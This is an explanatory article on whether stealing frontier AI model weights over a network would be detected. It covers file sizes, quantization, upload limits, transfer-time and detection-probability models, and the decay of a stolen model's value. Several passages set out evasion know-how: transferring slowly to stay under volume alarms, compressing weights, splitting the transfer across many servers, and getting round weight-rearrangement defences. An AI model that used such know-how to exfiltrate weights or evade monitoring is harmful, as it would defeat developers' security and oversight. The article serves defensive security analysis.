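# Would anyone notice terabytes of model weights leaving an AI developer's network?

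## The argument that a model is too big to steal quietly

Model weights are the numbers, or parameters, that an AI model uses to compute its answers. A developer sets them during training by running very large amounts of data through the model and adjusting the numbers until its answers improve. They then stay fixed when the model produces answers, a process called inference. The weights of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, fill hundreds of gigabytes to several terabytes. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer.

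Exfiltration is the unauthorised copying of data out of an organisation's control. "Theft" is a slightly misleading word for it, because the developer still has its own file afterwards. It therefore learns of the loss only if it detects the copying or if the stolen model later turns up somewhere else. Several organisations that work on AI security expect the size of the weights to make detection easier, because terabytes leaving a network ought to stand out.

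### Why a copy is valuable, and where the copies sit

Making a frontier model costs far more than running one. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American policy research institute RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated the computing cost of using a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). A thief would also need the architecture, the structure the weights fit into, but RAND noted that the weights themselves might reveal it.

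Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also explained in its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* that someone who runs stolen weights on outside hardware escapes the monitoring and safeguards that the developer applies to its own service. Stolen weights are commercially attractive to competitors, who could serve or adapt the model at negligible extra cost, according to *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), a paper on protecting weights in the memory of AI processors.

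During training, the weights sit in a training cluster, a large group of processors that work together on one model. The developer regularly saves a copy, called a checkpoint, to storage. When the model goes into service, the developer loads the finished weights onto inference servers, the machines that produce answers for users.

These locations differ in how closely the developer can guard them. As Jain and colleagues describe it, training happens on a few tightly managed clusters, and the weights keep changing throughout. For inference, the developer copies a fixed set of weights to many servers, often in data centres owned by cloud companies such as Amazon or Microsoft, and the weights stay in memory for as long as the service runs. The developer controls the software there, but the cloud company owns the machines and the cables between them, so some copies of a widely used model are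 on networks that the developer does not operate.

### Bytes, bits and the boundary

File sizes usually come in bytes and network speeds in bits per second. One byte is eight bits, so a connection rated at one gigabit per second carries at most 125 megabytes per second, and a file of one terabyte (a thousand gigabytes) is eight thousand gigabits.

Confusing gigabits with gigabytes changes an answer eightfold, and it happens in the research literature too. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a one-terabyte model's weights could leave in about a day through a service that sends "1000Gb" of traffic a day. Gb normally means gigabits, and at that rate the transfer would take eight days (own arithmetic). The estimate holds if the traffic is 1,000 gigabytes a day.

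The other distinction is between traffic inside an environment and traffic leaving it. Very large transfers are routine inside a data centre, and nobody would raise an alarm at a terabyte moving between two racks. Inference servers load all the weights into processor memory when a service starts, and if a model spans several racks, pieces of it travel over fast internal links. The size argument concerns outbound traffic, or egress, meaning data that crosses the boundary of the environment holding the weights at a point where the defender can count it.

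Developers can choose where to draw that boundary. It may be the data centre's connection to the internet, or it may enclose much less. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defence against the most capable state attackers, draws it around "Weight Enclaves". Each enclave sits in a single building and contains only the systems that need direct access to the weights. Researchers and other staff work in a wider network outside the enclave, so anything it sends them counts as outbound.

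### The four premises

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. The file that a thief needs is very large.
2. To reach the thief over a network, it must cross a boundary where someone counts the outgoing bytes.
3. Legitimate outbound traffic at that boundary is small enough, or predictable enough, for the extra bytes to show.
4. The defenders notice the extra bytes before the copy is complete.

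If all four hold, theft of the weights over a network is conspicuous.

Ryan Greenblatt gave an early and full statement of this argument in February 2024, in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a blog post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research. He contrasted weights with the much smaller things that defenders more often have to protect, such as source code or dissidents' emails. Weights are so large that a thief would have to use a substantial part of the inference servers' outgoing capacity, and Greenblatt thought this might be a serious obstacle even for someone who had taken over the machines. He noted that he is not a security expert and that no expert had reviewed the post.

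RAND relied on the same idea a few months later. Its report assumes that frontier models take up terabytes and will keep growing, "making their unauthorized duplication or theft easier to monitor or prevent". RAND interviewed 32 experts for the report, but it lists this claim among the technical assumptions that define the report's scope and offers no measurement to support it. The next assumption is that commercial models have to be available online at all times. This would make theft harder to monitor or prevent, because it limits how far a developer can isolate the models and guarantees a steady stream of legitimate outbound data.

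Anthropic was the first of these to report acting on the argument. In May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter security rules, it announced limits on how fast data could leave the environments that hold its weights. It wrote that such limits can "leverage model weight size to create a security advantage". The accompanying report calls the limits preliminary and more experimental than most of the hundred-odd controls introduced with them. The security rules exclude state attackers who specifically target the company and insiders with access to systems that process weights, so Anthropic was relying on size only against attackers such as ordinary criminals and corporate spies.

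In a second RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) studied the techniques and know-how behind AI models and found that these lack a natural "size defense". Some of the most valuable ideas in the field are compact enough to leak in an overheard phone call. The comparison gives good reason to think that weights are harder to smuggle out than ideas, but it doesn't show how hard it is to smuggle out weights.

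### What the premises take for granted

The first premise concerns the file a thief could use, which may not be the file the developer stores. In their mathematical model, Rinberg and colleagues assume that weights can't be compressed, so a thief has to send out every bit. Redwood Research's post allows that an intruder who controls the data centre could probably shrink the weights by some constant factor. A terabyte file would still be large after that, but the transfer would take less time and stand out less.

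The second premise holds only if everything else is secure. The post *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* notes that weights can leave a data centre physically, for instance on a hard drive, or through its internet connection, so the connection is the sole way out only if physical security is perfect. Rinberg and colleagues likewise exclude stolen hardware and uploads through a developer's laptop from their analysis. Rented hardware adds another difficulty, because the attackers Jain and colleagues consider read the weights from shared machines or their internal connections, outside the developer's own software. Bytes taken this way might never pass one of the developer's counters. The premise is weaker for a model served from many rented sites than for one kept in a facility that a single organisation owns and guards.

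The third premise holds if either of two conditions is met. The first is that normal traffic is small. Thiergart and colleagues base their standard on this condition. They explicitly assume that a protected model is substantially larger than the outputs that need to cross the boundary, and they call for other controls where it isn't. The assumption may well be false for a public service. Rinberg and colleagues write that inference providers often have to let hundreds of gigabytes a day flow in and out of their data centres, which adds up to a terabyte within days. Redwood Research's post predicts that the total output of a developer's best model over its lifetime will be no more than a few orders of magnitude larger than the model itself. That bound is useful for capping total output, but it is a weak basis for expecting theft to stand out. If lifetime output were a hundred times the size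 of the weights, one stolen copy would add one per cent to it (own arithmetic).

Alternatively, traffic may be heavy but predictable. Rinberg and colleagues count predictability as one of the defender's two main advantages, along with the size of the weights, because an inference server has a narrow job and mostly sends out text. They say the attacker's main advantage is that users expect to make an extremely large number of requests every day. A modest excess is easier to see in regular traffic if the defender has measured the normal level.

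The second and third premises also have to hold at the same boundary, and satisfying one can make the other harder to satisfy. Almost everything that leaves a company passes through its internet connection, but so does all of its ordinary business traffic, and a stolen file can blend in with it. Much less traffic crosses a tight boundary around the weights, but that boundary works only if every copy of the weights stays inside it, including checkpoints and the copies on rented servers. Thiergart and colleagues accept the drawbacks of a tight boundary. Their draft requires any transfer between enclaves that exceeds the outbound limit to travel on encrypted physical media, which they concede could make training across several sites infeasible.

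The fourth premise depends on people and procedures as much as on networks. In May 2025, Anthropic, the developer that had said the most in public about using size as a defence, described this premise as a goal. It wrote that it expected "over time" to reach limits so low that stealing the weights before detection would become very difficult.

### Slow, visible and noticed

Discussions of weight theft often conflate the claims that theft is slow, that it is visible in principle, and that defenders actually notice it. Each claim rests on different evidence and can be true while the others are false.

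Stealing a large file takes a long time only if data leaves the network slowly relative to the file's size. An enforced limit on the transfer rate can therefore slow theft by any route it covers, even when nobody is watching. If the limit makes theft take years, the defender has less need to detect it. Thiergart and colleagues want such limits built into hardware, where they should prevent theft of the weights even if every attempt goes undetected. Greenblatt's most ambitious version of the proposal has the same aim.

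A defender can in principle detect the theft if its records distinguish the extra bytes from normal traffic. To do this, the defender needs to count the bytes crossing the network boundary and know how much traffic is normal and how much that amount varies. Developers cannot assume they already know what is normal. Anthropic reported that introducing its outbound limits had forced it to understand how data was leaving its internal systems, which suggests that its earlier understanding was incomplete.

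A theft is noticed when an alarm goes off and a person or an automatic system acts on it within the response window, which lasts from the start of the copying to its end. Records that investigators read a month later can reveal a theft, but too late to stop it, and an alarm that sounds after a fast transfer has finished is of little more use. Detectors also raise false alarms over legitimate activity, and a security team that tunes them to stay quiet on busy days accepts that they will miss some real excess traffic.

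A slower transfer gives defenders more time to respond, but it can also be harder to notice because it adds less to each hour's traffic. Rinberg and colleagues distinguish leaks so fast that no person could intervene, leaks over days or weeks that a response team has a chance to catch, and leaks over months or years, after which the stolen model may have lost its value. The size argument is most persuasive for leaks over days or weeks. For slower leaks, its proponents rely on the model going out of date, which protects a commercial lead better than it protects the public from an old model that is still dangerous.

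File size, covered next, tests the first premise. Limits on outbound data test the second, since a limit protects only what crosses the boundary. The comparison with ordinary traffic, the review of traffic monitoring and the checks on model outputs test the third. Transfer times and the record of past data thefts test the fourth.

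## How many bytes a thief would need to take

The first premise, that a thief needs a very large file, depends on how many parameters the model has and how many bits the file uses to store each one:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Mistral Large 4 is a convenient example because the French company Mistral lets anyone download its weights. According to Mistral (2026), the model has 1.05 trillion parameters. At 16 bits each, they take up 1.05 trillion × 16 ÷ 8 = 2.1 trillion bytes, or 2.1 terabytes. At 8 bits they take up 1.05 terabytes, and at 4 bits about 0.53 terabytes (own arithmetic). A separate component for reading images has another 1.6 billion parameters, which add only about 3 gigabytes at 16 bits.

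Mistral also lists 52 billion "active" parameters, which readers can easily mistake for the model's size. Mistral Large 4 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only some of them for each token to reduce computation. Different tokens use different experts, however, so a complete copy has to include them all. Using 52 billion in the formula would underestimate the file size by a factor of about twenty.

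### Why developers serve models at reduced precision

A parameter, or weight, is a number such as 0.0137, and its precision is how finely the computer stores it. With 16 bits a computer can distinguish 65,536 values, with 8 bits 256, and with 4 bits 16. Quantization reduces the number of bits by rounding every weight to one of the values still available. This makes each weight slightly wrong, but a model's answers depend on billions of weights together and usually change little if the rounding is not too coarse.

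Developers accept these errors because memory is expensive. Halving the precision halves the memory the weights need, so the model can run on fewer or cheaper servers. Mistral released an earlier model, Mistral Large 3, at 8 bits per parameter for a single server with Nvidia's H200 or B200 processors. A 4-bit version fits on a server with H100 or A100 processors, which have less memory. *Mistral Large 3 (675B Instruct 2512 NVFP4)*, an entry on the listing site LLM Stats, says the 4-bit version is meant to lower resource requirements. The model has 675 billion parameters, so going from 8 bits to 4 shrinks the weights from 675 gigabytes to about 340 (own arithmetic).

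Developers already do much of this shrinking for their own reasons, so a thief who reaches an inference server may find a file half or a quarter of the size it would be at 16 bits per parameter. Training checkpoints can be larger than the weights, but a thief who only wants to run the model does not need the extra data.

### The size of a large open model

We can check the formula against Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, reported that the company released the weights in July 2026 and called the model the first open one in the three-trillion-parameter class. The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters in a 4-bit format, for which the formula gives 1.4 terabytes. The actual download is 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026) in the blog post *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*.

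The real file is about 11 per cent larger than calculated, or roughly 4.5 bits per parameter (own arithmetic). The difference is probably due to the shared scaling factor that formats of this type store with each small group of weights, and to the higher precision at which developers often keep sensitive parts of a model. The formula is accurate enough for security planning if the precision is known.

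Kimi K3 would fill 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits per weight, but a thief would need to copy only the 1.56-terabyte 4-bit version. Moonshot AI meant people to use this version, and it is not a cut-down copy of a better model that the company keeps for itself. The company trained the model with the same rounding it would have in use, a method called quantization-aware training, so that it would lose less quality.

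The comparison with Mistral Large 4 also complicates RAND's assumption that frontier models will keep growing. Kimi K3 has more than two and a half times as many parameters, yet its file is smaller than Mistral Large 4's would be at 16 bits. If developers keep lowering the precision of the weights, file sizes can rise much more slowly than parameter counts for years, but developers can't lower it indefinitely without making the model worse.

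### What is known about closed models

Developers of closed models rarely publish parameter counts, and the evidence about their file sizes varies in quality.

The best evidence of file size comes from a developer describing its own files in a formal safety document. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, refers to "multi-terabyte model weights" when it describes the company's outbound limits. The phrase is a passing description that doesn't give an exact size, name a model or state the numerical precision. A two-terabyte file could hold one trillion parameters at 16 bits or four trillion at 4 bits (own arithmetic), so the phrase reveals little about the model's design, but the first premise depends on the number of bytes.

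Elon Musk has given parameter counts for several of the Grok models made by his company xAI, but outsiders can't check them against published weights. According to Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla*, Musk announced that Grok 4.5 was built on a base model with 1.5 trillion parameters. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026* reports that he had earlier told an investment conference Grok 5 would have 6 trillion, twice as many as Grok 3 or Grok 4. If both statements are right, Grok 4.5 has about half as many parameters as Grok 4. That is possible, since a newer model can be better without being larger, but it makes Musk's figures a poor basis for projecting a trend.

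Forecasts of future Grok models are weaker evidence. tbreak's *Grok 4.6 and 4.7*, published before the release, put Grok 4.7 at 2.1 trillion parameters. In its filing for a stock market listing, SpaceX said it expected the next generation of Grok to reach "multiple trillions of parameters", according to *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026). A company has more reason to be careful in a securities filing than at a conference, but the filing describes a plan, and "multiple trillions" covers a wide range.

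Researchers often have to assume the size of a closed model. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each for a model similar to OpenAI's GPT-4, or 3.6 terabytes. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size when it released the model.

The table applies the formula to each of these figures (own arithmetic). It shows how much storage the weights would take up at each precision, whether or not the developer uses that precision.

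| Model | Parameters | Basis for the figure | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion | Published weights | 1.35 TB | 0.68 TB | 0.34 TB |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 trillion | Published weights | 2.1 TB | 1.05 TB | 0.53 TB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Published weights | 5.6 TB | 2.8 TB | 1.4 TB (actual file 1.56 TB) |
| Grok 4.5 | 1.5 trillion | Musk's statement | 3.0 TB | 1.5 TB | 0.75 TB |
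| GPT-4 | 1.8 trillion | Researchers' assumption | 3.6 TB | 1.8 TB | 0.9 TB |
| Grok 4.7 | 2.1 trillion | Press report before release | 4.2 TB | 2.1 TB | 1.05 TB |
| Grok 5 | 6 trillion | Musk's forecast | 12 TB | 6 TB | 3 TB |

The choice of precision changes a model's size fourfold, a larger factor than the difference in parameter count between Grok 4.5 and Kimi K3. A defender therefore cannot determine the size of the file from the parameter count alone.

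### Why the file on disk is only an upper bound

A thief would need to take at most the whole stored file. The minimum is the smallest copy that would still serve the thief's purpose, and that copy may be much smaller than the stored file.

People already use copies of open models that are less precise than the official releases. *Kimi K3 Cubic 2.5Bit*, a third-party version that anyone can download, stores the model at a nominal 2.5 bits per parameter. It takes up about 0.9 terabytes, a little over half the size of the official file (own arithmetic). Its makers present it as a showcase for a new format, so it is evidence of demand for smaller copies but doesn't prove that this one performs as well as the original.

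A thief might accept an even worse copy, having no paying customers to keep. Brown and colleagues found that small test models compressed by a factor of 16 or more kept much of their performance, though the largest compression factors they discuss are extrapolations. Their finding contradicts Rinberg and colleagues' assumption that weights can't be compressed.

It is uncertain how far the result applies to frontier models. Brown and colleagues ran their full tests on models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, and Mistral Large 4 is 150 times the size of the larger one. The sixteenfold figure comes from the smaller model. The 7-billion-parameter model lost considerably more of its performance at a milder reduction, but the two tests differed in other ways, so this doesn't show that larger models are harder to shrink.

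Brown and colleagues suspect the opposite. They found that the shrunken weights of a model with 70 billion parameters stayed very close to the originals. That is encouraging for a thief, but it doesn't establish that the copy would be useful, because they didn't run the model to see how well it still worked.

The choice of tests matters too. Brown and colleagues measured performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions and on predicting ordinary text. Customers also use frontier models for programming and research tasks that take hundreds of steps. A small rise in the error rate at each step could ruin such a task while barely changing a multiple-choice score.

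A thief would also have reason to limit how much the model is degraded. Anyone can download the open model Kimi K3 for free, and a thief who shrank a stolen model until it was no better than the best open models would have taken a large risk for something already available. A competitor who wants to sell access to a leading model therefore needs a good copy. Someone who wants a particular dangerous capability that open models lack might settle for a more degraded copy if the capability survives.

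A cautious defender would plan around the smallest copy that could plausibly be useful. If a sixteenfold reduction carried over to Mistral Large 4, the 2.1 terabytes would become about 130 gigabytes (own arithmetic). That is still far larger than most documents or source code, so the first premise still holds in a weaker form. But an alarm set to catch two terabytes leaving the network could miss it.

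### Making weights harder to shrink

Developers could try to preserve the size advantage by training models whose weights resist compression. Brown and colleagues tested this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it further with a penalty for regularities among the weights, reasoning that less regular weights are harder to compress. The model became 3 to 10 per cent harder to compress, depending on the measurement, which they call a modest gain.

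Making the copy ten per cent larger does little for a defender. It increases a 130-gigabyte copy to 143 gigabytes, whereas moving from 8-bit to 4-bit weights cuts a file in half. The experiment was a first attempt on one small model, and a developer might get a larger increase by applying the penalty throughout training. The penalty might also reduce the model's quality or make ordinary service less efficient, since the same regularities that help a thief may help the developer store the model at low precision.

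Brown and colleagues prefer a forensic watermark to the other defences they tested. The watermark is a hidden signature in the weights that can identify when and where a copy was taken. It would help a developer recognise a stolen model and trace the leak, but it leaves the size of the weights unchanged and wouldn't make the transfer any more conspicuous.

### Smaller models that are worth stealing

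Developers sell models in several sizes, and the flagship isn't the only one that needs protection. Of the three current commercial models listed in Anthropic's February report, Claude Opus 4.6 was the most capable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was less capable but still strong enough to need the company's stricter level of security, which is reserved for models that could give meaningful help with the threats it considers most serious, such as chemical or biological weapons. Some older models also needed that level of security, but Claude Haiku 4.5 did not.

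Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of these models. Less capable models in a product line are usually smaller, so the smallest file that Anthropic considers dangerous to lose may be much smaller than its flagship. The "multi-terabyte" description may therefore not fit every model under the stricter rules.

A smaller model can also be more attractive to a thief with limited means. Running a model with trillions of parameters takes several expensive processors working together, and a thief who can't afford them has little use for its weights. A defender who considers only the flagship's size will overestimate how much file size protects the developer's smaller models.

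### Whether part of a model has any value

A degraded copy contains the whole model at lower quality. A partial copy has pieces missing, and its value is harder to judge. Brown and colleagues assume that a partial copy is worth far less than a complete one, but they don't test this.

The assumption is reasonable for a thief who wants to run the model. A language model passes each token through a series of layers, and each layer works on the output of the one before. Kimi K3 has 93 layers. A thief who took only the first 62, two-thirds of the total, would have no direct way to turn their output into text.

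Part of a model could still be useful even if nobody could run it. If complete weights can reveal a model's architecture, a fragment might reveal some of it. A competitor interested in how a developer builds its models may therefore learn something from a theft that defenders interrupt halfway.

An intruder could also take the weights in pieces on separate occasions, because the weights don't change in service and the pieces would still fit together. Brown and colleagues tested a defence that Buck Shlegeris proposed in 2023, in which the developer regularly rearranges the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces taken on different days no longer match. They found that an attacker could get round the rearrangement for a single layer with little effort, but recovering a full model was much harder in their experiments. The defence may therefore make piecemeal theft harder,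 but a developer can't rely on it to make old fragments useless.

When calculating an intruder's chances, Brown and colleagues count a theft as failed if defenders detect it before the copy is complete. Under that assumption, defenders have the entire transfer in which to respond. They have less time if an incomplete copy is already useful, or if the intruder can come back for the rest.

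## How long the transfer takes, and the chance of being noticed meanwhile

The time that defenders have to stop a theft depends on the length of the transfer, which is a matter of division:

time in seconds = size in bits ÷ rate in bits per second

A terabyte is eight trillion bits, so sending one at 1 gigabit per second takes 8,000 seconds, or 2.2 hours. The table gives the time at other rates and for a copy of 130 gigabytes, the size Mistral Large 4 might have after a sixteenfold reduction (own arithmetic).

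| Sustained rate | 1 terabyte | 130 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 Gbit/s | 80 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 17 minutes |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 2.9 hours |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9.3 days | 29 hours |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 12 days |
| 100 kbit/s | 2.5 years | 120 days |

The rate in the table is the intruder's average speed over the whole transfer, added up across every machine involved. It can be far lower than the connection's rated speed, because other traffic uses the same line and the intruder may send data more slowly to avoid attention.

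The fastest and slowest rates differ by a factor of a million. Shrinking the file also shortens the transfer, but even a sixteenfold reduction shortens it less than moving two rows up the table. A defender who knows only the size of the weights therefore can't say whether a theft would take a minute or a year.

### Three speeds of theft

Rinberg and colleagues distinguish three regimes, ranging from leaks too fast for anyone to stop to leaks that last months or years. These correspond roughly to the top, middle and bottom of the table. In their example of the fastest, an intruder controls 10,000 servers and each leaks one ten-thousandth of the weights. For a one-terabyte model that is 100 megabytes per server, and at only 1 megabit per second each, the whole transfer would take about 13 minutes (own arithmetic). No single server would show a large transfer, so the defender has to add up the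 traffic of all of them. Even then, an alarm that a person has to read comes too late, and only an automatic cut-off or an enforced limit can help.

Transfers that take hours fall between this regime and the intermediate one of days or weeks. A company with security staff on duty around the clock could stop a 22-hour weekend transfer, but one that waits until Monday to read its alerts could not.

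Rinberg and colleagues argue that any scheme for detecting theft pushes an intruder towards the slowest leaks, because the intruder must either accept being caught or copy too slowly for the scheme to detect. This gives the defender more time, but a slower theft is worse for the intruder only if the extra months bring a real risk of discovery or if the model loses value during the copying.

### How a small daily chance adds up

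Suppose that defenders have the same chance p of noticing the theft on each day it continues, and that each day's chance is independent of the others. The theft goes unnoticed for one day with probability 1 − p and for T days with probability (1 − p)^T. The chance that someone notices it within T days is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^T

If defenders have a 1 per cent chance of noticing the transfer each day, the chance that they have noticed it is 10 per cent after 10 days, 63 per cent after 100 and 95 per cent after 300. At 0.1 per cent a day, it is only 26 per cent after 300 days (own arithmetic). Defenders would take 100 days on average to notice at the higher rate and 1,000 at the lower. Weak monitoring that is nearly useless against a week-long theft can therefore be good enough against one that takes a year.

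Assuming that each day's chance of detection is independent makes detection look more likely than it is. If the monitoring doesn't cover the route an intruder uses, it will miss the theft on day 300 for the same reason it missed it on day 1. If there is an even chance that the monitoring covers the route, and a 1 per cent daily chance of detection when it does, the overall chance of detection after 300 days is about 48 per cent instead of 95, and it can never exceed 50 per cent however long the theft goes on (own arithmetic).

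### When the speed of the theft changes the odds

A fixed daily chance of detection also leaves out an assumption behind the size argument, that a fast transfer should be easier to notice on any given day than a slow one. Replacing the daily chance with a hazard, the rate at which detection tends to occur while the theft is still undetected, helps to include this. When the daily hazard is small, it is nearly the same as the daily chance. Multiplying the daily hazard by the number of days gives the total hazard H, and the chance of detection over the whole theft is 1 − e^(−H).

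Now let the daily hazard be proportional to the transfer rate raised to some power a:

daily hazard = k × rate^a

Here k measures how strong the detector is. The theft lasts size ÷ rate days, with the rate now in bytes per day, so

total hazard = k × rate^a × size ÷ rate = k × size × rate^(a − 1)

The exponent a − 1 determines whether slowing down helps the intruder (own derivation). There are three cases.

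- If a is 0, the detector responds to the intruder's presence and takes no account of volume. The total hazard is then proportional to 1 ÷ rate, and a theft at half the speed is twice as likely to trigger detection, as long as the chances are small.
- If a is 1, every stolen byte carries the same risk. Checking a random sample of outgoing messages works roughly like this. Speed makes no difference, because the same number of bytes leaves in the end.
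- If a is greater than 1, the detector reacts disproportionately to large volumes, and slowing down makes the whole theft safer even though it lasts longer.

The next table shows the chance of detection before the copy is complete when the same theft takes one, ten or 100 days (own arithmetic, with invented detectors). It assumes that each detector has a hazard of 1 per cent a day against the ten-day theft.

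| Detector | Theft takes 1 day | 10 days | 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to presence (a = 0) | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| Same risk for every byte (a = 1) | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Responds to volume (a = 2) | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| Presence and volume detectors together | 64% | 18% | 64% |

If a defender relies only on volume alarms, an intruder can lower the chance of being noticed by transferring the data slowly. Many real alarms favor slow transfers even more than the one in the example, because they sound only above a fixed daily volume, and an intruder who stays below it can continue indefinitely without setting them off. Detectors that respond to an intruder's presence are more likely to catch a long transfer, but they may not have time to catch one that finishes within a day.

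The two kinds of detector cover each other's weaknesses. In the example, the chance of detection is at least 18 per cent at any speed. More generally, if the presence detector has a constant hazard b and the volume detector has an exponent of 2, the total hazard is at least 2 × size × √(b × k) at any speed (own derivation). Because the two strengths are multiplied, the minimum is zero if either is zero. Making one detector four times as strong doubles the minimum, and so does making both twice as strong. A company that already has good volume alarms may therefore gain more by getting better at finding intruders who send very little.

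Presence detection includes more than security software. An administrator may find an unfamiliar program while fixing something else, and routinely reinstalling a server may remove the intruder's access without anyone knowing it was there. The exponents here are illustrative. A defender would have to measure the real values, for instance by staging harmless transfers at different speeds and recording which the security team notices.

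At a given speed, the total hazard is also proportional to file size, whatever the exponent. A copy one-sixteenth the size carries one-sixteenth of the total hazard, so file size affects detection even where bandwidth is plentiful.

### An estimate for a model like GPT-4

Brown and colleagues applied a fixed daily chance of being noticed, p, to a theft of 3.6 terabytes, their assumed size for a model similar to GPT-4. They divided the size of the compressed file by the amount that could leak each day to get the number of days the transfer would take, T, and took the chance of success to be (1 − p)^T.

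For a service that sends only text, their inputs imply a leak of at most 0.6 gigabytes a day, or about 56 kilobits per second. At that rate, the full file would take 6,000 days to transfer, more than sixteen years. Making the file 32 times smaller, a reduction they assume but describe as extreme, would cut the time to about 190 days (own arithmetic). Making it 16 times smaller would cut the time to 375 days.

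They assume a 0.1 per cent chance of detection each day. The chance of success is then about 0.25 per cent for the full file and 83 per cent for the compressed one, so compression appears to make a theft likely to succeed when it would otherwise be very unlikely to. The next table changes only the daily chance of detection (own arithmetic).

| Assumed daily chance of detection | Success with the full file (6,000 days) | Success with a file 32 times smaller (about 190 days) |
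|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 55% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 0.25% | 83% |
| 1% | Practically zero | 15% |

The paper gives no measurement to support 0.1 per cent. It calls the value "highly situational" and says attackers would presumably adjust their activity to keep it fairly low. By that reasoning, the chance of detection depends on the attackers' activity, but the formula holds it constant.

The inconsistency matters little at 0.6 gigabytes a day, where a low daily chance of being noticed is at least plausible, but it matters more for the other services the paper considers. If users also receive images, the inputs allow about 31 gigabytes a day, so the full file takes 118 days to transfer and the shrunken one less than four. This fits the paper's summary, which reports a reduction from months to days. For a hypothetical future service that also sends voice and live video, the same inputs allow 23 terabytes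 a day, and even the full file takes under four hours. The leak is then almost 40,000 times faster than in the text-only case, but the formula still uses a daily chance of 0.1 per cent and puts the chance of success above 99.9 per cent (own arithmetic).

Brown and colleagues acknowledge in their list of limitations that their model doesn't account for the possibility that more activity raises the detection rate. In the terms used above, they set a to 0, so in their model a faster theft is always safer. They also leave out the computing needed to shrink the weights on the developer's own machines, though they acknowledge that defenders could notice it.

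The paper's main conclusion holds up better against these objections than its percentages do. A smaller file reduces the total hazard proportionally under every exponent, so compression helps the thief whether or not detection depends on speed. The theft's chance of success depends mostly on the daily chance of being noticed, a figure the paper assumes.

### Whether a slow theft is still worth completing

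A thief who needs 190 days to transfer a model ends up with one that is at least 190 days old. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has measured how long each leading model stays ahead of all others on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than fifty tests. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. The next 17 models to lead, up to June 2026, each did so for less than 100 days, with a median of about seven weeks. Epoch counts a change of leader whenever a model beats the top score, and some of those differences were too small to be statistically meaningful, so the practical leads were moderately longer.

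In 2023, a thief who began a six-month transfer on release day could still have ended up with the best model in the world, but at the pace of 2026, several other models would have overtaken it by the time the transfer finished. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or about 7 points in 190 days (own arithmetic). That is close to the gap of about 8 points between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

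A model keeps some value after a better one is released, because a competitor whose own models are a year behind would still want it. But a thief has little to sell once open models are as good. The lag between closed and open models is therefore a better measure of how long a stolen model stays valuable than the time it spends in first place.

Epoch AI estimates that open models lagged the leading models by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. For each day, it took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. This method favors open models, because they can count as having caught up while scoring slightly lower. If the open model's score has to be strictly higher, the lag grows to six months. Both figures may be too small, since open models tend to do worse on tests that aren't public, and the leading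 companies don't always release their most capable models.

A later measurement on a different index gives a similar range. According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the best open model on 3 December 2026 was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka dates closed models from their public release and notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A thief who took an unreleased model would therefore have longer to profit from it before open models caught up.

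These lags determine how fast a leak must be to serve a commercial purpose. A thief who starts copying a one-terabyte model on release day must average about 0.8 megabits per second to finish within four months. For a 130-gigabyte copy, 0.1 megabits per second is enough (own arithmetic). Even with the file shrunk by a factor of 32, the text-only leak in Brown and colleagues' estimate would take just over six months. If the developer withdrew the model from its servers before the copying finished, the thief might never obtain the rest.

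All of this assumes that the thief wants a competitive product and that the field keeps moving fast. If progress slowed or open developers stopped releasing their best models, the same slow theft would be worth more.

A more basic objection is that a model's dangerous capabilities remain dangerous after a better model appears. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack needs a model that is good enough for the attack, whatever its rank. For example, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the organisation's findings, the open model GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, even though it was well behind the best closed models in cyber capability at the time.

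The same example limits the objection, though, because once anyone can download a model that writes such attacks, a stolen model with the same ability adds little to the danger. The theft gives an attacker that ability earlier, by roughly the time open models take to catch up with closed ones. For cyber capabilities, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate of that gap on GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch's cyber index. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, estimated four to seven months by testing the earlier GLM-5.2. That model matched a closed model from four months before on narrow tasks, but only one from seven months before on longer exercises in simulated networks. AISI had previously measured a gap of six to ten months. The two organisations use different tests, so Epoch's later and slightly higher estimate doesn't show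 that the gap has started to widen again.

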